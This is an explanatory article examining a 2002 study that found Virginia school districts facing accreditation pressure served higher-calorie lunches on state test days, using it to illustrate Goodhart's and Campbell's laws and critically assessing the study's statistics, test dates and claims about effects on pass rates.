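# Extra calories in Virginia school lunches on test days as an example of Goodhart's law

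## School test targets, lunch rules and Goodhart's law

The economists David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found in *Food for Thought* (2002) that some Virginia school districts served lunches with more calories on state test days than on the days around them. These districts had at least one school in trouble with the state over its test results, and districts without such a school showed no such rise. The study was a working paper before the *Journal of Public Economics* published it in 2005. The extra calories are an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are under pressure to improve it.

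The case depends on two sets of rules with separate purposes, one for judging schools and one for feeding children.

### How Virginia judged its schools

Virginia's Board of Education adopted new Standards of Learning (SOL) in June 1995, setting out what every pupil should know in English, mathematics, science, and history and social science. The SOL tests started in spring 1998, and pupils took them in grades 3, 5 and 8 and after certain high school courses. In October 1997 the board also rewrote its accreditation rules to make a school's accreditation depend mainly on its pupils' results. The main rule was that at least 70 percent of a school's pupils had to pass the tests for the school to keep full accreditation, according to *Virginia's Standards Make All Students Stars* (2000), an admiring account from ASCD, an educators' association. The threshold for third-grade science and history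 was 50 percent.

Few schools met the standard at first, with only 118 of roughly 1,800 fully accredited in 1999-2000, according to *Review of Factors and Practices Associated with School Performance in Virginia* (2004) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's oversight body. By December 2000, 78 percent of schools still fell short, as Portner reported in *Virginia Reacts to Complaints By Tweaking Timing of Tests* (2000).

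JLARC staff wrote in early 2004 that state law and regulations gave the board no sanctions to impose on schools without full accreditation, although Figlio and Winicki use the word "sanctions" throughout. A school in the lowest category, "accredited with warning", had to write a three-year improvement plan and undergo an academic review. A team of experts spent several days with the principal and teachers, sat in on lessons, and came back if the school kept struggling. Schools could eventually lose their accreditation, but ASCD put the earliest date for that at the 2006-07 school year. In spring 2000, then, a school that fell short faced mostly a bad public label, with a more serious penalty some years off. This still put real pressure on principals and superintendents, even though no school was about to be closed.

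It is also a little unclear which schools Figlio and Winicki counted as threatened. They write that a school faced sanctions if fewer than 70 percent of its pupils reached minimum proficiency. Yet they count a sanctioned school in only 21 percent of Virginia's districts. With only 118 schools fully accredited, the 70 percent rule would almost certainly have given a higher figure, so they must have used a narrower category. It was most likely the warning status, though they do not name it. A "threatened district" is a district with at least one school in that category.

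The date of the tests is also puzzling. Figlio and Winicki place the fifth-grade tests in the week of March 6, 2000. But Portner reported in December 2000 that the state required schools to test between three and six weeks before the end of the school year, and a March test would fit that rule only if the school year ended by the middle of April. The rule may have been different in the spring, since ASCD mentions that the board had already adjusted the test date once. The comparison of menus depends on having the right week.

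The menus in the study come from the 1999-2000 school year, so federal penalties played no part. The No Child Left Behind Act, which required every state to test pupils and act on schools that kept missing their targets, did not pass until 2001.

A threshold like Virginia's makes pupils just below the pass mark especially important to a school, because the pass rate measures only the share of pupils who reach the minimum score. Suppose 68 of a school's 100 fifth graders would pass mathematics. The pass rate stays at 68 percent if the best pupil improves, or if a pupil who could not add learns to add but still fails the test, even though that pupil may have learned more than anyone else in the school. But if two pupils who would each have missed the pass mark by one question get one more question right, the school reaches 70 percent. Economists call such pupils marginal. They need only a very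 small improvement that lasts through the test, so even a bigger lunch could affect a school's rating.

### What the lunch rules allowed

Nearly all public schools take part in the National School Lunch Program, which dates from 1946 and pays schools a federal subsidy for each lunch that meets its nutrition rules. About 28 million children a day got meals through it in fiscal year 2002, according to *School Lunch Program* (2003), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Children whose family income is at or below 130 percent of the poverty line eat free. Those between 130 and 185 percent pay a reduced price. Everyone else pays more, though the government subsidizes their lunches too.

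The children who get free or reduced-price lunches are, to a large extent, the children at risk of failing. JLARC staff found that the share of pupils in the lunch program was the best predictor of SOL scores. Together with the share of black pupils and the share of adults with a college degree, it explained almost two-thirds of the variation in scores between Virginia's school districts. These are district-level figures, so they do not show which children failed. Figlio and Winicki describe the pupils below the passing threshold as overwhelmingly low-income. They give no number, but low-income pupils were very probably overrepresented in that group. A school could therefore reach many of its marginal pupils on test day through the cafeteria, where they already ate.

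The program's rules also allowed schools to change the menu from day to day. Originally, schools had to include set portions of particular foods in each lunch. In the early 1990s, several studies found that school meals did not meet important nutritional goals. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the program nationally, responded with a reform that Figlio and Winicki date to 1993, and Congress followed with a law in 1994. After these changes, lunches had to supply a third of a child's recommended daily calories, protein, calcium, iron, and vitamins A and C, with no more than 30 percent of calories from fat and 10 percent from saturated fat.

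Under the reform, a lunch no longer had to meet these standards by itself, because reviewers averaged the nutrients over a school week. For example, a district planning for an average of 800 calories (an invented figure) could serve 800 every day, or 860 on three days and 710 on the other two. The reform also encouraged districts to plan menus with software that computed the nutrients in each meal, so a food service director could see how swapping dishes would change the calorie count. Schools also had some freedom over the weekly total, so they could serve more calories in a test week without necessarily adding a lighter day to balance them.

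Figlio and Winicki argue that hardly anyone would have noticed the extra calories, partly because the Department of Agriculture audited the lunches while education authorities judged the scores. In fact, the department set the rules but state agencies carried out the reviews, and GAO notes that these agencies were usually departments of education. The two kinds of oversight were therefore less separate than Figlio and Winicki assume, but they are probably still right that few people would have noticed. States often checked nutrition as part of a broader review every five years, and for districts that planned menus by nutrients, the reviewer looked at only one week of menus. A week with extra calories on test days could still meet the nutrition standards, and the procedure did not require reviewers to compare the menu with the testing calendar.

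### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law began as a half-serious remark about money. In the early 1970s central banks began to steer by measures of the money supply, and each country chose the measure whose link to national income, and hence to inflation, had looked most stable. By 1975 many of those links had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give this as the original formulation. The history comes from *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an uncredited first-person account on a central banking blog. It reads as Goodhart's own and calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line".

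As Steele explained in *What is Goodhart's Law?* (1999), a pattern in data can be real, rather than a coincidence, and still depend on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. If those institutions change, people may behave differently and the pattern may disappear. A test score can be a decent guide to what a child knows when little depends on it, but become a worse one after the state ties a school's accreditation to it.

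The wording most people know came 22 years later, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audits of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had used almost the same words the year before. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and much stronger, because he described a tendency, while her sentence, taken literally, means that no target can remain a useful measure.

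According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion separately, and apparently earlier. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator, such as crime rates or test scores, to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it tends to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a school program in Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to the gains in the children's test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions that were going to be on the final test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the aim of the teaching.

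All of these statements rely on a distinction between a goal and a proxy. The goal is what somebody wants, which in Virginia was for pupils to learn what the standards listed. (That learning may serve further goals. Manheim points out that people want education to produce good workers, curious minds and informed citizens, and that these aims often conflict.) A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of something harder to measure. Learning is hard to observe directly in hundreds of thousands of children, so the state used the pass rate as a proxy.

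Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. A school is gaming if it gives its marginal pupils a heavier lunch on test day and they score slightly better that afternoon without knowing any more. Tutoring the same pupils until they understand fractions is not gaming, even if the school chose them for the sake of its rating, because the pass rate rises when they know more. Gaming does not require breaking a rule or lying, and extra food on a stressful day might even be a kindness.

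### Other ways to raise a pass rate

Researchers had already begun to list the ways schools respond to test targets before they added lunch menus. In an article on school accountability in Texas, Deming (2016) described the general worry that schools will raise scores in the easiest ways and neglect things that matter to pupils in the long run but that the test does not measure.

A school can easily raise its pass rate without anyone learning more by exempting weak pupils from the test. In *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, Cullen and Reback (2006) studied this practice in 1990s Texas. They worked out which groups of pupils a school would gain most from exempting under the state's rating formula, then checked whether exemption rates followed these incentives. They found "a moderate degree of strategic behavior". Figlio and Winicki, citing an earlier version of the paper, say that schools did this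 by classifying pupils who might fail as disabled.

*Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) examines how schools in Florida classified pupils as disabled after the state introduced a new test in 1996. Pupils with that classification did not count toward their school's score. Figlio and Getzler used records from six large counties to follow individual pupils over time, so they could separate changes in how schools labeled children from changes in which children enrolled. After testing began, schools reclassified poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled at significantly higher rates. Most of this happened in low-income schools close to failing the state's standard, where a few scores could decide the rating.

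Teachers can also tamper with the answers, and Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt reported evidence of this in a 2001 working paper. Or a school can keep weak pupils away on test day. Figlio found in *Testing, Crime and Punishment* (2006) that schools gave low-scoring pupils harsher suspensions than other pupils around test time.

Reclassifying or suspending a pupil leaves a record that an auditor can check. Figlio and Winicki thought changes to school food would be much harder to police. A district could feed its pupils a little better without excluding any of them from the test or altering answer sheets.

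## What the study found on school menus

To find out whether districts fed pupils more on test days, Figlio and Winicki needed menus for individual days. The Department of Agriculture occasionally asks school districts for such details, and in spring 2000 it had asked a random sample of 23 Virginia districts. Figlio and Winicki used the elementary school lunches because younger pupils have fewer dishes to choose from, which makes the menu a better guide to what ended up on a child's tray. The records cover only what schools served, so they don't show how much children ate.

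The 23 districts looked much like the rest of the state. About 37 percent of their pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunches, compared with 36 percent in Virginia as a whole. The sampled districts were smaller (4,200 pupils on average, compared with 5,800), and more of them had a threatened school (30 percent, compared with 21 percent). None of these differences was statistically significant, so each could easily be due to chance. Thirty percent of 23 is about seven, so the study compares seven districts that had a threatened school with 16 that did not.

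The fifth-grade tests ran for three days, starting on Monday, March 6. Figlio and Winicki compared each district's lunches on those days with its lunches on the other days of that week and of the weeks before and after. A district with complete records would supply three test-day menus and twelve others. Comparing each district with itself prevented districts that always serve large lunches from creating a false effect.

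The choice of week is a weakness in the study, because early March does not fit well with the end-of-year testing rule that Portner described. Virginia's later test schedules suggest an explanation. The Virginia Department of Education scheduled the spring 2014 writing tests, including the one for grade 5, between March 3 and April 4. In 2015, it did not start testing the other subjects until April 13. If the state already split the tests this way in 2000, fifth graders probably took only the writing test in the March week and took mathematics, science and history later in the spring, outside the weeks in the study. This is a guess based on schedules from at least 14 years after the menus. If there was no state test that week, the change in the menus would need another explanation.

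### Calories on test days

Across all 23 districts, school lunches averaged 815 calories on test days, barely more than the 812 in the week before and 806 in the week after. A clear rise appears only when Figlio and Winicki separate the threatened districts from the rest.

| Average calories per lunch | Week before | Test days | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23 districts | 812 | 815 | 806 |
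| Threatened districts | 761 | 863 | 745 |
| Other districts | 835 | 793 | 834 |

A result like this deserves some suspicion, because researchers who find nothing in a whole sample can keep splitting it until some subgroup shows an effect by luck. But separating out the districts facing sanctions was the obvious split to make. Figlio and Winicki explain that they expected the strongest response from those districts, which had the most to gain from a few extra passing scores.

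Lunches in the seven threatened districts averaged 753 calories over the two surrounding weeks and had 110 more on test days. Lunches in the other 16 districts averaged about 835 calories and had 42 fewer on test days. The difference between the two changes is 152 calories. The average for the whole sample hardly moves because the larger rise in seven districts and the smaller fall in 16 nearly cancel.

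Lunches also varied considerably from day to day for ordinary reasons. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 220 calories. The middle half of days spanned 108 calories in the district with the steadiest menus and 355 in the least steady. A jump of 110 calories from one day to the next would therefore not be unusual. It is more surprising as an average over several districts, but if each district supplied one menu a day, the figure of 863 calories comes from at most 21 menus.

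Figlio and Winicki used a regression to judge whether the change was larger than chance would produce. In simplified form, it is:

calories = the district's usual level + *a* × (test day) + *b* × (test day in a threatened district)

Each bracket equals 1 when its description is true and 0 otherwise. The usual level is a separate number for each district, which economists call a fixed effect. The number *a* is the change on test days in districts without a threatened school. The change in districts with one is *a* + *b*, so *b* is how much the two changes differ.

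The estimates were −47 calories for *a* and 140 for *b*. Adding the two gives a net rise of 93 calories in threatened districts, a little less than a medium banana and about 12 percent of their usual lunch. These figures differ somewhat from the ones worked out by hand, probably because the regression also uses the two days of the test week that had no tests.

The estimated difference of 140 calories had a standard error of 49, which is how far the estimate would typically differ from the true value through chance alone. The true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, which here means between 43 and 237 calories. If there were no real difference between the two groups, an estimate this large would occur about 1 percent of the time.

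About a third of the 140-calorie estimate comes from the lighter lunches in the other districts. If something lowered calories across Virginia that week, such as a seasonal menu change, threatened districts would also have served lighter lunches had they not been under pressure, and 140 is the right measure of the pressure's effect. But if the fall was chance, or if the other districts had their own reasons for serving light lunches on test days, counting it exaggerates the response, and 93 is the better number.

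The working paper's abstract in effect treats the fall as chance, since it describes districts without threatened schools as not changing their menus. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the estimated 47 calories 9 percent of the time, and researchers usually require 5 percent or less. It is a little inconsistent to treat the fall as no change and also count it as a third of the main result.

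Figlio and Winicki do not report a standard error for the net rise of 93 calories, but it can be calculated approximately from the standard errors they report for the 140 (49) and the 47 (28). The two groups contain different districts, so their errors are independent and the squares of their standard errors add up. Subtracting the square of 28 from the square of 49 leaves roughly the square of 41. The net rise therefore has a standard error of about 41 calories, which gives a range from about 12 to 173. It is still significant by the usual convention, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the 140.

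*Scholarly Citings* (Viadero, 2002), a short item in Education Week, reported that lunches in threatened districts had on average 140 more calories on test days than lunches elsewhere. The gap on those days was in fact 70 calories (863 against 793). The 140 is the difference between the change in threatened districts and the change in the others. *Eating Your Way to Higher Test Scores* (2003), a summary by NBER, which issued the working paper, gives the 863, 761 and 745 calorie figures for threatened districts but leaves out both the fall in the others and the fact that the average across the whole sample stayed the same.

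### Vitamins, protein and fat

If threatened districts had served better or bigger meals on test days, other nutrients should have increased along with calories. Figlio and Winicki could measure calcium, vitamins A and C, and the shares of calories from fat and protein. They could not measure iron, which some research links to mental performance over somewhat longer periods.

None of these nutritional measures rose reliably. Compared with the change in other districts, vitamin C in threatened districts fell by 12 milligrams, against an average of 33, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Vitamin A also fell, but by an amount that could easily be chance. So could the rise in calcium, which was 48 milligrams with a standard error of 46. The share of calories from fat barely changed.

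Figlio and Winicki describe the added food as "empty calories", meaning energy without much other nutritional value. The menus only partly support this. Figlio and Winicki write that protein fell, but they measured it as a share of calories, and a smaller share of a larger lunch can contain as much protein or more. In threatened districts, protein went from 17 percent of 761 calories in the week before the tests to 16 percent of 863 on test days, a slight increase from about 129 calories of protein to 138.

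Calories in a school lunch that do not come from fat or protein come almost entirely from carbohydrate. By the same arithmetic, using the rounded shares, roughly two-thirds of the 110 extra calories were carbohydrate, a quarter were fat and the rest were protein. This would fit a larger helping of bread, potatoes or dessert. The figures do not separate sugar from starch, so it is unclear whether schools added the glucose that Figlio and Winicki had in mind when they cited experiments on food and thinking.

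### False test weeks and missing districts

A difference of 140 calories would mean little if similar differences turned up in ordinary weeks. To check this, Figlio and Winicki ran the same regression on six false test weeks in February and March 2000, pretending that the tests had started on Monday, or on Tuesday in the week of Presidents' Day. The table gives their estimates in calories. The last column, added here, is the sum of the other two.

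| Week starting | Change in other districts | Extra change in threatened districts | Net change in threatened districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | −11 | +42 | +31 |
| February 14 | −28 | −22 | −49 |
| February 21 | −38 | +60 | +22 |
| February 28 | +1 | −45 | −44 |
| **March 6 (tests)** | **−47** | **+140** | **+93** |
| March 13 | −12 | −49 | −61 |
| March 20 | +10 | +1 | +11 |

The largest difference in any false week was 60 calories, less than half the 140-calorie difference in the real test week, and none of the positive differences came close to statistical significance. Figlio and Winicki write that two of the six estimates were negative, but their table lists three. This error doesn't affect their argument, which depends only on no other week showing a comparable rise.

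The check also addresses the possibility that threatened districts always served their heaviest lunches early in the week. Because the tests fell on Monday to Wednesday, such a habit could have appeared in the regression as an effect of testing. But the false weeks used nearly the same weekdays, and their differences average almost exactly zero.

This check is weaker than six separate trials would be, because each regression covers three weeks and neighboring false weeks share many of the same menus. The regressions for February 28 and March 13 also count the real test days as normal days. If threatened districts served 140 extra calories on three of those twelve normal days, that alone would lower the false estimates by about 35 calories. The actual estimates were −45 and −49, so most of what looks like ordinary variation in those two weeks may be due to the test days. The other four comparisons,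 which don't include the test days, gave differences of 42, −22, 60 and 1 calories.

The first column of estimates shows that districts without threatened schools served 47 fewer calories in the test week, but also 38 fewer on the false test days in the week of February 21, when nothing in particular was happening. Their menus seem to vary this much normally, so chance is the more likely explanation for the test-week drop, and 93 calories is a more sensible estimate than 140 of what threatened districts added. The net rise of 93 is still three times as large as the biggest rise in a false week.

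In their other check, Figlio and Winicki left out one district at a time and reran the regression, 23 times in all. There were so few threatened districts that a single one with a very unusual menu in the week of March 6 could have produced the whole result. The difference stayed between 121 and 158 calories whichever district they dropped. Even the lowest estimate, 121 with a standard error of 53, was significant at the 5 percent level, though their phrase "very strongly" significant is generous. They add that dropping single districts made no real difference to the results for the false weeks.

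So no single district is responsible for the pattern. Two or three districts could still have happened to serve high-calorie lunches in the same week, and the check does not increase the sample size.

### The published article

All the menu figures so far come from the 2002 working paper, and those in the 2005 journal article are different. The psychiatrist Raj Persaud wrote about the article in *Feed their bellies and their minds will follow*, a column for the British education magazine Tes. He reported that lunches averaged 825 calories in the testing period, 737 in the week before and 743 in the week after.

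The column's figures cover only districts where at least half the schools were under threat, judging by their 1999 test scores. In the working paper, one such school was enough for a district to count as threatened. The average sampled district had between ten and eleven schools, so a district with one threatened school out of ten would count as threatened in the working paper but would not be in the column's figures.

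In the column's figures, the rise over the average of the surrounding weeks is 85 calories, compared with 110 in the working paper. If pressure from the state caused the heavier lunches, one might expect a larger rise where half the schools were in trouble, since a district's menu affects all of them. The rise was smaller, but a gap of 25 calories is well within the margin of error for so few districts, so it is not much evidence against the idea.

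Persaud gives no figures for the remaining districts, so his numbers can be compared only with the working paper's before-and-after averages for threatened districts, not with its figure of 140. In the journal abstract, Figlio and Winicki kept the claim that threatened schools served more calories on test days but dropped the claim that other districts did not change their menus.

The two versions also differ slightly on nutrients. Vitamins A and C fell a little during testing in both, but calcium fell in the figures Tes reported and rose in the working paper. Both changes in calcium look like noise. Persaud first calls the test-day lunches "more nutritious", but later writes that there was no evidence for this. He also writes as if pupils ate the calories listed, although Figlio and Winicki had only the menus.

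## Whether the calories raised scores and whether it was deliberate

The menu records bear directly only on whether threatened districts in Virginia changed their menus. Whether the changes raised pupils' scores and whether anyone intended that result are separate questions that need their own evidence, because a food service director could have tried to raise scores and failed, or raised them without meaning to.

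### Pass rates in the threatened districts

Figlio and Winicki looked for an effect on scores by asking whether the threatened districts that added the most calories also had the best results. For each district, they subtracted average calories on the surrounding days from average calories on test days. They then ran a regression across the individual schools in these districts. In simplified form, it is:

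pass rate = constant + *c* × (last year's pass rate) + *d* × (extra calories on test days ÷ 100)

Because the regression includes the previous year's pass rate, it compares schools that started from a similar level. *d* is how many percentage points higher the pass rate was, on average, for every 100 extra calories. Figlio and Winicki estimated it separately for each of the five fifth-grade tests. For scale, the last column of the table gives the change in the statewide pass rate from 1998 to 1999, taken from a report to the Virginia General Assembly.

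| Fifth-grade test | Points per 100 extra calories | Standard error | Statewide change, 1998 to 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11.1 | 3.3 | +4 |
| History | 6.1 | 3.9 | +13 |
| English (reading) | 5.8 | 3.3 | +1 |
| Writing | 2.0 | 3.7 | +16 |
| Science | 1.6 | 3.1 | +8 |

All five estimates are positive, but only the one for mathematics is statistically significant. Figlio and Winicki call the results suggestive and write that readers should take them "very cautiously, because of the small sample size".

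"Food for Thought" also uses its estimates to calculate gains for a typical threatened district, which added 110 calories, and reports 11 percent in mathematics and 6 percent in both English and history. Those figures are for 100 calories. An increase of 110 calories would give about 12 percent in mathematics, 6 percent in English and 7 percent in history.

The regression shows that schools in districts with larger calorie increases did better than their previous results predicted, compared with schools in other threatened districts. The NBER summary states that districts that increased calories "experienced increases" in pass rates of 11, 6 and 6 percent, which the regression doesn't show. Figlio and Winicki don't report how much pass rates in these districts rose.

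The estimates in the published article seem to be smaller. According to Tes, 100 extra calories were associated with a rise of 4 to 7 percent in mathematics, English and history pass rates. If so, the mathematics estimate fell by more than a third, from 11 percent in the earlier version to at most 7 percent. The article used a stricter definition of a threatened district, and a change of this size is unsurprising when the standard error is 3.3. The difference is still a good reason not to quote the 11 percent figure by itself.

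### Too few districts

The regression includes every school with fifth-grade results in the threatened districts, which could be several dozen. But all the schools in a district have the same calorie figure, so there are only about seven different figures to compare. Having more schools in a district makes the estimate for that district more accurate, but doesn't add another calorie figure. A single district that happened to combine a big lunch with a good year in mathematics could therefore change the overall result. Figlio and Winicki checked for this in the menu results by dropping one district at a time, but they report no such check for the pass rates.

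Having so few districts also makes the standard errors unreliable. Figlio and Winicki used clustered standard errors, which allow for schools in the same district tending to have good and bad years together. The method estimates chance variation among districts from their distances to the fitted line. This works well with 40 or 50 districts, but with seven, each district pulls the line noticeably toward itself. The distances then understate the chance variation, and the standard error usually comes out too small.

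The paper's significance levels already include a partial correction for the small number of districts. In a large sample, an estimate as big as the one for English would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, but the paper reports 14 percent, which is about right for six or seven districts. With the same correction, the probability for mathematics is about 2 percent, and the plausible range for the effect is roughly 3 to 20 points. The mathematics result is still significant, but the correction assumes that the standard error of 3.3 is sound.

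There were also five tests, and so five chances to find an apparent effect. If calories had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one result as strong as the one for mathematics could be as high as 10 percent. All five estimates are positive, but they aren't independent evidence of an effect, because they come from the same schools and the same seven calorie figures, and a district that is improving will often improve in several subjects at once.

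The mathematics estimate is also suspiciously large. Statewide, 49 percent of fifth graders failed mathematics in 1999. In a school with a similar failure rate, a 12-point gain in the pass rate would mean that about a quarter of the failing pupils passed because of lunch. If scores follow a bell curve, average scores would have to rise by about 0.3 standard deviations, and by more among pupils who ate the school lunch if others brought their own. A 12-point gain would also be three times the statewide gain in mathematics over the previous year, when teachers were getting used to a new test.

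### Other reasons for the gains

Even a precise estimate would not show that the food raised scores, because a district worried enough to change its lunches probably also did other things, such as giving practice tests or extra tutoring. If the most worried districts did more of all these things, calories and pass rates would rise together even if the food had no effect.

Pass rates were also changing a great deal for reasons that probably had little to do with food. The Virginia General Assembly report mentions Caroline County, where the pass rate in fifth-grade writing rose from 39 to 69 percent in a year, and Buckingham County, where it rose from 47 to 72 percent. At Tidewater Park Elementary in Norfolk, no fifth grader passed the history test in 1998, and 51.4 percent passed in 1999. The local press picked out these extreme cases, but if pass rates changed even half as much in a few of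 the seven districts, a link with calories could easily appear by chance.

Figlio and Winicki could have tested the effect of food better with the data they had. They left the other 16 districts out of this regression because those districts did not seem to be manipulating their menus. But if a bigger lunch helps children concentrate, it should help whatever the reason for serving it. Calories varied in those districts too, and including them would have more than tripled the number of districts. An even better test would compare pupils who ate the school lunch with pupils at the same school who brought food from home, since both groups had the same teachers and test preparation.

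### Whether pupils ate before the tests

Viadero reported that the testing experts she consulted were skeptical of the findings, and she pointed out that it was unclear whether pupils took the tests before or after lunch. The timing is important because Figlio and Winicki rely on a very short-term effect of food on thinking. If pupils took the tests in the morning, Monday's lunch came too late for Monday's test, and its effect would have worn off long before Tuesday's. Schools seeking this effect would then have needed to change breakfast, and the study has no data on breakfasts.

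A more serious problem is that writing may have been the only test given in the week of the March 6 to 8 lunches. Writing was a separate fifth-grade test with its own pass mark, 32 points out of 44. If it was the only test that week, pupils took the mathematics test weeks later, and the lunches could not have raised their mathematics scores.

In that case, those lunches could have affected only the writing scores, where the estimate was 2 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is no sign of an effect. The mathematics result would count against the food explanation, because it would show that the regression can produce a large and significant "effect" of lunches on a test that pupils had not yet taken.

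The 23 districts may not have tested on the same days. Portner wrote in December 2000 that many schools chose to test early in the period the state allowed, so that scores would come back in time to decide who needed summer school. If districts had a similar choice that March, some of the study's test days were ordinary days for some of its districts. Counting ordinary days as test days usually makes a real change in menus harder to detect, so it is not a good explanation for the extra calories. But it makes it even harder to tell which pupils took which test after which lunch.

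The state's schedule for spring 2000, together with the districts' own calendars, would settle the matter. Without them it remains open.

### Research on food and thinking

Figlio and Winicki relied on earlier experiments in which glucose, the sugar that the body uses for energy, briefly improved people's thinking, so they did not have to show from seven districts that food can help pupils on a test. They cite two 1998 reviews, by Benton and Parker and by Pollitt, Cueto and Jacoby, and write that glucose raised scores on a set of psychological tests and on verbal intelligence.

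Most of these experiments took place after an overnight fast, so they mainly show how calories affect people with empty stomachs. Pupils in threatened districts already got about 750 calories at lunch on a normal day. Adding 110 calories to a full meal is a very different treatment, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same benefit. Figlio and Winicki reply that the length of the fast and the time of day made no difference in a 2001 experiment by Sünram-Lea and colleagues, but that experiment tested healthy young adults rather than ten-year-olds.

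Later research doesn't support a large, quick benefit either. Fritz Schiltz and Kristof De Witte ran a randomized experiment with sugary drinks in classrooms of young children (*Sugar Rush or Sugar Crash?*, 2022). A single drink made the boys more restless and did not improve their test results. The children were younger than fifth graders and were given a drink rather than a lunch. Still, the experiment is closer to the Virginia case than studies of glucose in fasting adults, because it tested sugar on children in real classrooms.

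Better food over a longer period may help a little. Michael Anderson, Justin Gallagher and Elizabeth Ramirez Ritchie (2018), in *School Meal Quality and Academic Performance*, studied California's public schools over five years. They compared how scores changed when a school switched to a healthier meal supplier with how they changed at schools that did not switch. Scores rose by about 0.03 to 0.04 standard deviations. The Virginia mathematics estimate implies an effect eight to ten times as large from a few heavier lunches. The California schools served better food all year, while the Virginia schools served more food on test days, but a gap this wide makes the Virginia figure hard to believe.

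A study of food benefits also suggests that what children eat over several weeks matters more than what they eat on the day of the test. *Yes, the Social Safety Net Matters for Student Performance* (Gassman-Pines and Bellows, 2018) compared children whose families had just received their benefits with children whose families had received them three weeks before the test. The first group presumably had plenty to eat that day, yet scored slightly lower in both reading and mathematics. Gassman-Pines and Bellows think the second group did better because they had eaten enough for several weeks and had less stress at home.

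No one seems to have published a replication of the Virginia comparison with menus from another state or year, so the findings on extra calories and pass rates both rest on one sample from one spring.

### Whether districts meant to raise scores

The Tes column calls it an "inescapable conclusion" that districts changed their menus to improve test scores. Figlio and Winicki write more cautiously of an "apparent attempt". Their evidence is circumstantial but has some weight.

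Figlio and Winicki's best evidence that the increase was deliberate is that calories rose only in districts with a threatened school. A holiday, a delivery problem or a statewide change in supplies would probably have affected the other districts too, and the false test weeks make a regular menu cycle an unlikely explanation. Most food service directors also had a degree in nutrition or a professional certificate, so they had the knowledge to raise calories on purpose. Figlio and Winicki presume that directors knew about the research on food and thinking, but give no evidence that any particular director did.

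They also argue that districts raised calories, which research had linked to short-term performance, and left other nutrients alone. This is weaker evidence of a plan to raise scores. A larger helping of bread or potatoes is a cheap and easy way to make a lunch more filling, and it would produce much the same figures even if the cook didn't know that glucose could affect performance. The estimates for the other nutrients are also too imprecise to show that they stayed the same.

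Figlio and Winicki considered a kinder explanation, that schools served favorite foods to cheer pupils up on a stressful day. One district in the sample told them that its best-selling elementary school meals were pizza, cheeseburgers and tacos. Schools in the sample served one of the three on 35 percent of test days and 34 percent of other days. They served pizza on 15 percent of test days and 16 percent of other days. Figlio and Winicki concluded that this explanation was "quite unlikely", although they couldn't rule it out.

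But those percentages seem to cover all the sampled districts together. A rise in the threatened districts and a fall in the others could have canceled out, as they nearly did with calories. Figlio and Winicki don't give the separate figures for threatened districts that they would need to rule this out. Their check also covers only three main dishes, ranked by sales in a single district, so it would miss an extra dessert or a bigger portion. A dessert would fit the extra carbohydrate quite well.

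Figlio and Winicki quote no menu planner, principal or superintendent as saying that the district added food because of the tests, and they cite no memo or email. The only interview they describe is the one about favorite meals. It's also unclear how pressure to raise scores would have influenced the menus, because the state rated individual schools, while the study's menus were district-wide. Somebody concerned with scores would have had to speak to the menu planner, or the planner would have had to think of it alone.

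Even a director who added food because of the tests might not have seen it as manipulation. Many adults believe that children concentrate better when they have eaten well, and a director could have acted on that belief simply to help the pupils. Viadero seems to have meant something like this when she described the schools as perhaps "innocuously" gaming the system.

Research on later accountability rules gives some evidence that test pressure can affect pupils' health, but it doesn't help much in judging whether schools raised calories deliberately. In *Adequate (or Adipose?) Yearly Progress*, Patricia Anderson, Kristin Butcher and Diane Schanzenbach (2017) studied Arkansas schools under the No Child Left Behind Act. They counted a school as under pressure if the pass rate of its lowest-scoring group of pupils was within five percentage points of the required level, and found that this pressure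 slightly increased the share of pupils who were overweight. Figlio and Winicki had also worried about obesity, but three lunches with 110 extra calories each add only 330 calories a year. The effect in Arkansas must have come from something much bigger than test-day menus, such as less time for exercise or worse food all year.

The most direct way to learn whether the seven districts raised calories deliberately would have been to ask them, ideally before the study became public. Their menus from later that spring would also help. If the state held the mathematics, science and history tests then, a district that had deliberately added calories on test days would have had an even better reason to do it again.

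## What the case shows about optimizing a proxy

It is doubtful whether threatened districts added calories because of the tests, and whether more pupils passed as a result. If both were true, the lunches would be a clear case of gaming, but they would still illustrate only some of the ways a proxy can fail under Goodhart's law.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator (in Virginia, the state) that cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it. They say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy makes its statistical relationship with the goal collapse. They distinguish four variants by what causes the collapse.

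*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a pass rate equals what pupils have learned plus some luck, choosing schools with high pass rates also means choosing lucky schools. A school that has just cleared 70 percent is therefore a little more likely to have had a good year than a bad one. This happens with every imperfect proxy, even if nobody cheats. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.

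*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy to values so unusual that its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in wind stronger than it can measure. This has little to do with the lunches, because neither a pass rate of 71 percent nor a lunch with 110 extra calories is extreme.

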